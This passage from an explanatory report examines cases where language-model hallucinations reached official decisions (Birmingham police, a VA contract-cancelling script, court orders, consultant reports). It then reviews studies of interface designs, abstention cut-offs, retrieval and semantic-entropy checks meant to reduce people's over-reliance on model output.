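The group would probably have banned the fans even without Copilot, but a more accurate account of Amsterdam might have led it to press for alternatives. The false claims had more opportunity to influence the second decision, on 24 October, because the chair intended to rely on the written report for "a wholly fresh consideration". But by then Maccabi Tel Aviv had announced it would not take up any tickets for its fans, so the second decision had little practical effect.

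### Damage to confidence in the police

The MPs found that the affair had seriously damaged trust in the force, especially among Birmingham's Jewish community. The force had also failed to consult local Jewish representatives before the ban and had wrongly told the advisory group that Jewish groups had raised concerns. These failures would have caused anger without any AI, so it isn't possible to say how much of the lost trust was due to Copilot. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation. Guildford has since retired.

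In August 2026, the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. It saw signs of possible gross misconduct by Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member. The staff member is alleged to have obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford and the officer are alleged to have failed to make sure that the report was accurate. The IOPC stressed that its notices do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

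### A script that chose contracts to cancel

In March 2025, software engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a script that used language models to find contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that the government could cancel. The VA runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans. Lavingia worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, and had no experience of government or health care. According to the news organisation ProPublica, Lavingia finished the first version on the second day of the job.

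ProPublica obtained the code and the prompts and published an analysis of them in June 2025. The script worked in two steps:

1. A model read the start of a contract and extracted details such as its number and total value.
2. A model read the same opening pages and decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that could go.

Both steps used only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The opening pages often contain little beyond summary information, so the model could miss the part that explained why the work was necessary. Lavingia said that the VA had a contract only for older models. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text.

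The script produced three different kinds of error, and only some of them were hallucinations.

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the model sometimes read an outdated version of a contract and sometimes picked up an irrelevant number from the page. The repeated value suggests a shared cause, such as a number in standard contract wording, because random misreadings would have produced many different amounts. The error should have been easy to find, since anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure more than a thousand times, and the correct values were available in public databases.

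**Missing information treated as a reason to cancel.** For one contract, the model marked every field "not found" but still labeled the contract "munchable" because it had found no evidence of essential medical work. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. Its full text described the lifts as critical safety devices. A script that referred empty results to a person would have sent this contract on without a recommendation.

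Some errors came from the prompt, which told the model to spare contracts for "direct patient care" but did not explain how a hospital works. The model therefore flagged contracts for internet service for cancellation, correctly describing them as several steps removed from patients. It flagged more than 500 contracts because the prompt listed their tasks as ones that VA staff could easily do. A model that never hallucinated would have made the same recommendations if it followed the prompt. ProPublica found that the only instructions added in response to past mistakes dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, so the revisions pushed it towards flagging more.

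The wrong contract values are the most conspicuous hallucination, but they were probably not the reason most contracts were listed. The model's stated reason nearly always included some version of "direct patient care". A wrong value could have made a contract look like a bigger saving, but Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the values.

### What happened to the flagged contracts

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica later reported that, according to the VA and Lavingia, staff reviewed everything on the list before deciding what to cut. By June 2025, its reporters had found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. GIJN's *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files* describes how, to confirm the cancellations, reporters looked up the dates on government contracting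 websites and then tried to speak to people who knew the work.

The script also cannot have selected many of the contracts that the VA cancelled. In early March, the Department of Veterans Affairs announced cancellations worth about $1.8 billion in *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), but Lavingia did not start work until 17 March. The VA might have used the script when it later reconsidered some of those contracts.

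A review published by the VA's inspector general in September 2026 covered 2,210 contract actions, which can be whole contracts or parts of them (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The VA had terminated 435 of these, worth about $1.1 billion, and had reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775. Even if all 435 had been on Lavingia's list, the VA would have terminated fewer than a quarter of the flagged contracts.

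Some overlap between the script's list and the VA's cancellations would happen by chance, so the two dozen cancelled contracts on the list do not prove that the script influenced decisions. If the VA had picked 435 of its roughly 76,000 contracts at random, about 11 would have been among the 2,000 that the script flagged. This comparison is rough, because it mixes contracts with contract actions and the reporters probably did not find every cancellation. Even a much larger overlap would not prove influence, since officials were looking for the same kinds of contracts that the script was meant to flag. To show that the script changed a decision, someone would have to find a contract that officials had meant to keep until they saw it on the list.

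How well the staff could review the list is also uncertain. *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a summary of the inspector general's review on the blog Bureaucracy Times, reports that on 21 February 2025 officials received 1,049 contract actions to review and get approved in less than 11 hours. One person would have had about 38 seconds for each action, and 20 people dividing the list would have had about 13 minutes for each. Some offices did not finish, and senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. An internal email from before Lavingia's arrival limited the justification for keeping a contract to 255 characters.

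These examples show that "human review" at the VA could be very brief, although they predate the script and so do not show how staff treated its list. If the later reviews were equally rushed, staff would have followed a recommendation to cancel almost automatically. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) refers to the same time pressure in its headline. Its summary adds that the terminations generally complied with the requirements, though a compliant termination can still end a contract that a hospital needs.

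In June 2025, senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the inspector general to examine how the VA had used AI. They wrote that most of the more than 650 terminated contracts their staff analysed seemed to be for services to veterans or critical operations (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025). This supports their concern about the cuts, but the analysis covered terminations from 20 January onward, starting long before the script existed.

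Bureaucracy Times attributes the VA's inflated savings figures to a dashboard that miscalculated values and to officials who did not understand contracting terms, not to the language-model script. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) compares the $1.1 billion with the $120.9 billion that the department first reported. One entry listed more than $21 billion for a contract action worth $74 million.

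### Court orders written by one side's lawyer

In American courts, judges often ask the lawyer for one side to draft an order, which the judge can then edit or sign. This saves time when the judge has already decided what to do, but errors in the lawyer's research can end up in the court's stated reasons.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated a trial court order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The order had denied a woman's request to reopen her divorce, which she made because she said she had not received proper notice of the proceedings. Her former husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order. When she pointed out the invented cases on appeal, the lawyer responded with a brief that contained more of them. The appeals court sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The judges suspected that AI had produced the citations, but did not establish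 which tool the lawyer had used.

The opposing lawyer and the judge both have a reason to look up an invented case cited in an ordinary brief. The lawyer wants to defeat the argument, and a judge who writes the order has to describe the case accurately. A judge who signs a lawyer's draft may only read it quickly. Suppose that opposing lawyers miss 50 out of 100 invented cases. If judges who write their own orders miss 20% of those 50, 10 would reach an order. If judges who sign a draft miss 80% of them, 40 would. If the opposing lawyer does not see the draft before the judge signs it, 80 of the original 100 would.

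Later readers may trust a citation more once a judge has signed the order containing it. A lawyer who doubts a case in an opponent's brief may accept it in a court order. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the woman had reason to examine the order because she had lost, but a losing party who cannot afford an appeal may never look up the cases it cites.

A 2026 ruling by the Supreme Court of Georgia, in the murder case of Hannah Payne, dealt with a trial court order that cited nonexistent cases. The order, which a prosecutor had drafted, refused Payne a new trial. The jury had convicted her in 2023, before the order was written, so the invented cases cannot have influenced the verdict and could only have affected whether she got another trial. That is still serious in a criminal case, because when the prosecution drafts an order, its mistake can become part of the court's reasoning about whether a person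 should stay in prison.

Neither ruling establishes that the trial judge would have decided differently with accurate citations. The woman in the divorce case might also have lost under real precedents. An appeal court can reject an order for unsound reasoning without working out what sound reasoning would have led to. The High Court in London did rule on the outcome in the British prosecution described earlier.

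### Reports by consultants

Governments also base decisions on reports they buy. Deloitte's health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cited research papers that do not exist. The firm stood by its recommendations. A KPMG report also contained invented references.

No one has shown that either report changed a decision. An invented reference may support a claim that is true, or one that no official used. To trace an effect, an investigator would have to find a recommendation that depended on a false reference and show that officials adopted it because of that reference. So far, the reports are evidence of poor checking by the firms and their clients, but not of harm to patients or taxpayers.

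### What a single case can establish about cause

The clearest causal evidence in these cases shows what did not cause a decision. Reliable dates alone rule out the written police report as a cause of the first ban, and the script as a cause of the 585 cancellations. Such conclusions are easy to overstate, because ruling out one piece of model output, such as the invented match, does not rule out the others.

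Case reports can prove that an error got past particular people. A single court order that cites invented cases refutes the claim that judges always catch them. But to show that the error changed the decision, an investigator has to know what those people would have decided without it, and they may not know themselves. They also have reasons to shade their answers, since an official can defend a decision by saying the error made no difference, or avoid blame by saying the software was at fault.

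The question may not have a simple answer when a decision had several reasons. Suppose the threats from local people and the false claims about Amsterdam would each have been enough for a ban. Removing either would leave the ban in place, yet the group might have relied on both. An inquiry that asks only whether the outcome would have changed would conclude that the false claims did not matter.

The cases investigators examine are not typical either. Most became public because somebody powerful or determined objected to the decision. Easily proved errors, such as an invented match, are also overrepresented, whereas establishing how far the account of Amsterdam was exaggerated took interviews with Dutch police. Reframing and omissions are therefore probably rarer in case reports than in the decisions themselves.

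Institutions sometimes reconsider a decision, which partly tests whether the model's errors affected it. If a trial judge reconsiders a vacated order using real cases and reaches the same result, the invented cases probably mattered little, although the judge may also be reluctant to change the ruling. The Birmingham group's second meeting could have been such a test if the police had corrected the evidence first. Researchers could still run one by giving some experienced safety advisers the original police report and others a corrected version, then comparing how many in each group recommend a ban.

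## Trials of interfaces and workflows meant to limit over-reliance

Designers have tried several ways to help readers of model output decide what to check, help that the senior officers in Birmingham did not have. Some interfaces show the model's confidence, or display its reasoning or sources. Others make people commit to their own answer before they see the model's.

A good remedy leads people to reject more wrong output without rejecting much more correct output or taking much longer. Counting only the rejected errors can mislead. Suppose 50 of 1,000 referral summaries give a wrong dose, and a new warning helps doctors catch 15 more of them but also makes them doubt 5% of the 950 correct ones. The clinic then corrects 15 more errors but makes about 48 needless telephone calls. Those calls are worthwhile if the drug is methotrexate, because dosing errors can be fatal, but they would not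 be if the errors were in postal addresses.

Measures that don't change the interface have had mixed results. Pay and immediate feedback helped people reject wrong answers in the puzzle experiments, but doctors in the Qazi trial followed planted errors despite 20 hours of AI training.

### A traffic light for doctors

Qazi's group then tested a confidence cue. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put significant errors into the advice for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a percentage and a red, orange or green light. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95%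 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This figure combines results for right and wrong advice, so it could hide a drop in scores when the advice was right. If the cues made no difference when the advice was right, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong, roughly half as much as each planted error lowered doctors' scores in the group's earlier trial. If the cues lowered scores by 5 points when the advice was right, they must have raised scores by about 20 when it was wrong.

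Both patterns give the same average score when half the advice is wrong, but their averages would differ in a clinic where less of the advice is wrong. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong, the first pattern would raise the average by about 0.8 points and the second would lower it by about 3.7. Even a one-point loss on each case with right advice would outweigh the 0.8-point gain. Scores don't measure harm, though, and a hospital might accept many small losses to prevent one dangerous mistake.

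The same doctors saw both the benchmark figure and the light, so the result can't show which of them helped. According to the trial's registration, the colour of the light was based on the average confidence in the recommendation as rated by three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. An average below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy gave a red light, a higher average gave orange, and only 100% gave green. Averaging can hide a low rating from one model. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 85%, ratings of 60%, 100% and 100% would average 87% and produce an orange light, the same colour as three ratings of 99%.

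GPT-5.1 also gave the advice. It may have had little trouble flagging errors the researchers had planted, but in ordinary use it would have to flag its own. The lights could therefore be less accurate in a clinic than in the trial.

### When the cue is wrong

Even a fairly accurate cue gives many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a red light appears on 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones:

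| Per 1,000 recommendations | Half are wrong, as in the trial | One in 20 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, advice wrong | 400 | 40 |
| Red light, advice right | 50 | 95 |
| No red light, advice wrong | 100 | 10 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 89% | 30% |

Doctors who find that most red lights are false alarms may learn to ignore them. The 10 errors without a red light could also be harder to catch than if the system had no lights, because advice without a red light looks safe.

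Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested how people respond to confidence cues unrelated to whether an answer is correct. They showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug. They randomly assigned whether the answer was right and, for participants who saw a confidence cue, whether the cue was high or low. Participants who saw a cue rated accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. The uninformative cue therefore changed ratings about as much as correctness did, and the researchers found no sign that it had less influence on ratings of wrong answers.

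Both effects were small, and wrong answers still scored well above the middle of the scale. One wrong answer gave a starting dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol that was five times too high. But the participants were only rating a screenshot, and someone about to take the drug might check the answer more carefully.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One assumed that a confident system had already checked its answer, so it didn't need checking again. Another said they would "probably not use AI again" after a confident mistake.

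### Highlighted figures in a search tool

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better vehicle had more cargo space for its length. Some people used a search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5, which tended to give the wrong cargo space for a vehicle in the fifth and last task.

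| | Search engine | Model-based tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choice, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, last task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

In the last task, nobody who got a wrong answer from the tool asked it again. People rated the tool's and the search engine's results as equally reliable, so they probably did not notice the mistake. If one choice in 20 were like the last task, the tool would save about three hours per 100 choices and add about two mistakes. Many people would accept that trade-off when choosing a vehicle, but not when choosing a drug dose.

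In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3. For some, the tool highlighted figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. For others, it also highlighted the remaining figures in green. On the hard task, 26% of people without highlighting made the right choice, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the two easy tasks was high in every group, so the highlighting did not seem to reduce it.

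Highlighting helped mainly by prompting people to ask again, which they did more often when they needed to. Of those with highlighting who began by asking the tool to compare the two vehicles directly, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question in the hard task. In the second task, where the first answer was usually right, 5 of 24 did so.

However, the researchers had made asking again unusually effective by giving the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the hard task. An ordinary tool might be more likely to repeat its error. Even with this help, more than 40% of the people who saw highlighting chose the wrong vehicle.

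### Doubt about an answer, a step or a word

A long answer may be right in most places and wrong in one, so a single confidence score can hide the error. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested ways of showing a model's uncertainty at three levels of detail. The study gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty cue. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

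| Doubt shown for | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 45% | 77% | 62% |
| Each step | 48% | 82% | 65% |
| Each word | 43% | 89% | 65% |

None of the cues clearly improved accuracy or changed how long people took. Shading words made people agree with the model more often overall, even though the shading was meant as a warning. The diagram made people less likely to click on a source (32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without a cue), perhaps because studying the diagram felt like checking.

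Poor cues may explain the disappointing results. The researchers balanced the questions by correctness and by the model's level of uncertainty, but did not select answers for which that uncertainty was accurate. If they balanced the two together, high uncertainty was as common on right answers as on wrong ones, and nobody could have used it to do better. In the SUV experiment, by contrast, the researchers had arranged for red figures to coincide with errors.

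Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more right answers.

A model can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, found that such phrases reduced over-reliance and made people's answers to medical questions more accurate, particularly when the model wrote in the first person. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. The rise in accuracy implies that the phrases prevented more errors than they caused, at least with that study's mix of right and wrong answers. If a model began every answer with "I'm not sure", the phrase would not help readers choose which answers to check.

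### Reasons that help and reasons that persuade

An explanation can make a bad answer more convincing, even though people often hope it will expose the error. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation also reduced over-reliance.

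Results with doctors are mixed too. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues described earlier, explanations did not undo the harm from biased advice. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors agree more with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

Ahn, Park and colleagues ran a Korean trial with 118 doctors, reported in *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System*. Some doctors received a rationale with the model's advice, and others received the advice alone. The two groups did not differ significantly in trust or willingness to accept the advice. But reviewers had judged essentially all of the advice to be in line with guidelines or clinically valid, so the doctors had little or no wrong advice to catch.

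The most favourable result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without a model. The other groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its list of five possible diagnoses, or its step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

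Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify the model's errors. Their figures for how often doctors followed its diagnoses give little support for that:

| Format of the advice | Wrong diagnoses followed | Right diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 25% to 31% | 81% to 90% |
| List of five | 63% to 80% | 75% to 88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 91% to 94% |

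The ranges cover cases with right and wrong explanations. Doctors who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better because they followed more of the right diagnoses, and because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Their advantage remained after statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy. It was not significant in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, although those cases left less room for improvement.

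The doctors followed correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the explanation was wrong and 91% when it was right. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, flawed explanations should have put them off. The explanations may have persuaded the doctors without helping them much to check the diagnoses.

The list of five did worst, but the comparison is not exact because GPT-4 erred on partly different cases in each format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem complete, which discourages doctors from considering a diagnosis that is not on it.

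### What makes an explanation checkable

An explanation is checkable if readers can compare it with something other than the model's own account in less time than it would take them to do the whole task. A summary might say that the methotrexate patient takes 15 mg because her joints are still swollen. That sounds medical but gives the specialist nothing to check the dose against. If the summary shows "Methotrexate 10 mg once a week, cut from 15 mg in March" beside the wrong dose, the specialist can see the error in seconds.

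The quotation has to include enough of the source for the reader to check the claim. Quoting only "15 mg in March" would seem to support the wrong dose. Quotations are also little help with omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no quotation beside it.

The skin study by Chanda and colleagues showed that sources can mislead too. Doctors often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, even though they had first rated each passage with the relevant sentences highlighted. They had probably examined the sources more closely than most users would.

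Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without proving the answer. They suggest that systems flag weak search results and mark whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject. They also cite an experiment in which even randomly selected citations increased people's trust. A link is therefore useful only if someone opens it and can tell whether it supports the claim.

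### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. They might have to wait, ask for the advice or record their own decision first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced over-reliance on AI advice, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that these steps also require more effort.

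The SUV experiment is consistent with this dislike of extra work. People rated the search engine much lower than the model-based tool, even though the search engine gave far better results on the hard task. Using it took twice as long, and people had to find and combine the measurements themselves.

Recording a decision first gives people something to compare with the model's answer. It may also make them reluctant to change their minds when the model is right. The trial by Everett and colleagues, described earlier, is the most direct comparison of the two orders among doctors:

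| | Model first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Would use the tool in daily work | 96% | 95% |

The differences in overall score and time could be due to chance. But doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Deciding first may therefore have kept some doctors from benefiting from good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite other research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards.

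Six doctors, all in the doctor-first group, did not fully follow the instructions. When they were excluded, deciding first took 92 seconds longer per case, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The doctors evidently did not mind much, since almost everyone in both groups said they would use the tool.

The trial was not a good test of protection against errors. The researchers did not plant any, and GPT-4 alone scored higher than doctors with conventional resources, so following its advice was usually a good policy. Deciding before seeing the advice is supposed to help in the minority of cases where the model is wrong. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to decide before or after seeing the advice, include some wrong advice, and report the results for those cases separately.

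The order also affected the model's answers. When the doctor went first, the model repeated more of the doctor's diagnoses, as reported earlier, and included all of the doctor's next steps in 52% of sampled cases, compared with 24% when the model went first. A designer could avoid this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's, then hiding the result until the doctor has answered. Any agreement between them would then be better evidence that they are right.

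*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies cognitive forcing outside medicine, to AI-assisted writing, and looks at trust, over-reliance and perceived critical thinking. Perceived critical thinking is a weak substitute for behaviour, because people can feel they have thought hard about a plan and still approve a mistake in it.

### The remedies compared

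In several of these studies, half of the output was wrong. Errors are rarer in daily use, so any loss of correct output would matter more there. A dash in the table means there is no separate figure.

| Remedy | Trial | Wrong output rejected | Right output accepted | Time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy and traffic light | *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | – (overall score up 7.6 points) | – | – | Effect of a wrong light |
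| Coloured figures | Spatharioti and colleagues | Right choices on the hard task up from 26% to 53% or 58% | No clear change | Some extra, for follow-up questions | Tools that repeat the error when asked again |
| Doubt shown for answer, step or word | Villavicencio and colleagues | 43% to 48%, compared with 48% without a cue | 77% to 89%, compared with 83% | No clear change | Cues that reliably track errors |
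| Doubt in words | *I'm Not Sure, But* | More | – (overall accuracy rose) | – | Doubt about answers that are right |
| Explanations | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Less | More | – | Explanations designed to be checked |
| Clickable sources | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | More | More | – | Sources that only seem to support the answer |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Spitzer and colleagues | About 70%, much the same as with a diagnosis only | 91% to 94%, compared with 81% to 90% | – | The same errors in every format |
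| Citations that seem supportive | Chanda and colleagues | 35%, compared with 92% when none did | 77%, compared with 34% | – | Citations assigned at random |
| Doctor decides first | Everett and colleagues | – | – (8.9 points lower on final diagnosis and next steps than with model first) | 57 seconds longer per case, possibly by chance | Separate results for wrong advice |

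## Checks before output reaches the user, and legal duties to check it

Warnings and explanations leave the user to catch the model's errors. Developers can also try to stop errors before they reach the user by supplying the model with documents, letting it decline to answer, or checking its claims.

### Retrieval and its limits

A retrieval system splits documents into passages, searches for those that best match the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from the passages instead of from memory. This helps with rare facts, which models learn badly in pretraining, and with anything that changed after training. But the search can miss the relevant passage, or the model can misread a passage it is given. The error in the methotrexate summary was a misreading, since the right dose was already in the prompt.

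Legal research tools are the best-tested retrieval products. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on more than 200 legal questions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and a Westlaw tool more than 34%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated 43% of the time. Retrieval therefore seems to have reduced errors by about 60% at best and 20% at worst. The tests date from 2024, and the products have changed since.

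A newer test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), used a harder set of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular American states had particular unemployment insurance rules. It compared two commercial tools with STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped to build.

| Tool | Right answers | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing rules found |
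|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correction | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw AI mostly reported rules that did not exist, often because it had found a law on a related subject. Lexis+ AI mostly left out rules, which a lawyer reading its list would find harder to notice. Lexis+ AI also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all states. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context.

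The last row uses a corrected version of the answer key, a survey that government lawyers had spent six months compiling. Of the 181 rules STARA reported that seemed not to exist, 135 were real and the lawyers had missed them. Afane and colleagues fully corrected only STARA's results, so the commercial tools may also be somewhat better than the table suggests.

Even when few claims are unsupported, many long answers can contain at least one. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight combinations of search method and model on European data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%. In one GPT-5 system, only 1.5% of the claims about data protection were unsupported, but answers averaged 18 claims, and 20% of answers contained at least one unsupported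 claim, compared with about 24% if errors were independent. Changing the search method while keeping GPT-5 raised the share of affected answers from 20% to 36%, so a hospital or law firm that buys a retrieval system should test the search as well as the model.

### Declining to answer below a cut-off

Abstention means the model gives no answer when its chance of being correct is below a cut-off. The right cut-off depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

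Suppose the referral tool can state the patient's dose or leave it blank and tell the specialist to telephone the practice. A call costs 1 unit, and a wrong dose costs 20. If the model is right with probability p, stating the dose costs (1 − p) × 20 on average, which is less than the cost of a call when

> p > 1 − (cost of no answer / cost of a wrong answer) = 1 − 1/20 = 95%

An example with 1,000 summaries, each containing one dose, shows what the cut-off does. The model assigns a 99% probability of being correct to 700 doses, 90% to 200 and 60% to 100, and these probabilities are accurate.

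| Cut-off | Wrong doses stated | Doses left blank | Right doses withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 0 | 0 | 1,340 |
| 80% | 27 | 100 | 60 | 640 |
| 95% | 7 | 300 | 240 | 440 |
| Never answer | 0 | 1,000 | 933 | 1,000 |

Raising the cut-off from 80% to 95% prevents 20 wrong doses but withholds 180 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong dose counts as 20 units of loss. If it counts as only 5, the best cut-off is 80%, and raising it to 95% increases the total loss from 235 to 335. The penalty scoring described earlier builds in the same trade-off. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer at cut-off t, which is 19 points at 95%.

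The calculation assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that the system applies the cut-off, and current models often fail on both counts.

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the cut-off in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of small open models. At a cut-off of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the cut-off rose, but at cut-offs of 75% and 90% they scored worse than a model that never answers.

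A separate program can enforce the cut-off instead, but it needs a good estimate of the probability. A model's stated confidence may be useless for this. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the models' stated confidence in their answers about radiology reports barely correlated with accuracy (0.124 at most). Grok's stated confidence was ten out of ten for 69% of its answers.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate selector to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model. On trivia questions, the selector let through 30.9% of answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A filter that used the model's own calibrated confidence let through 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. Out of 100 questions, users would therefore get about 26 right answers with the selector instead of 16, and between four and five wrong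 ones either way. The selector would still leave 69 questions unanswered. On a second set of questions, it did worse than never answering, so a clinic would have to test any cut-off for letting answers through on its own records before relying on it.

### Comparing several answers by meaning

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a test. They sample about ten answers to the same question and group those that mean the same thing, which they define as each answer implying the other. "10 mg once a week" and "10 mg weekly" go in one group and "15 mg weekly" in another. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

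> semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Ten answers that agree give an entropy of 0. A split of eight to two gives 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69. A developer can withhold or flag answers with high entropy.

Farquhar and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer received a higher entropy than a right one, where chance is 50%. Their method, semantic entropy, scored 79% on average, compared with 69% for a version that ignored meaning and looked only at the wording. Results on newer models are weaker. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on four small open models, and semantic entropy scored between 51% and 76% depending on the task. For summaries of news articles, the task most like a referral summary, it scored 52% to 56%. The study sampled only five answers per question, which may explain part of the drop. But a method that uses the probability the model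 assigned to its own words, and needs only one answer, did better on summaries and question answering with all four models.

Semantic entropy also can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024). If a confusing record leads the model to read the dose as 15 mg in all ten samples, the entropy is 0 and the wrong dose looks certain.

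One error can make the next more consistent across repeated samples. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. These later claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones. For example, once a draft contains "15 mg", a model may reliably add "inadequate response to 15 mg" because the phrase fits the existing text.

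### Looking up each claim

Another approach is to break the output into separate claims and check each one. A second model checking from memory may rely on much the same training text as the first. Giving it the first model's source doesn't fully solve the problem. If the first model took a Veterans Affairs contract's value from an outdated version, the second could easily read the same number there. Checking the public contract database instead would give the current value.

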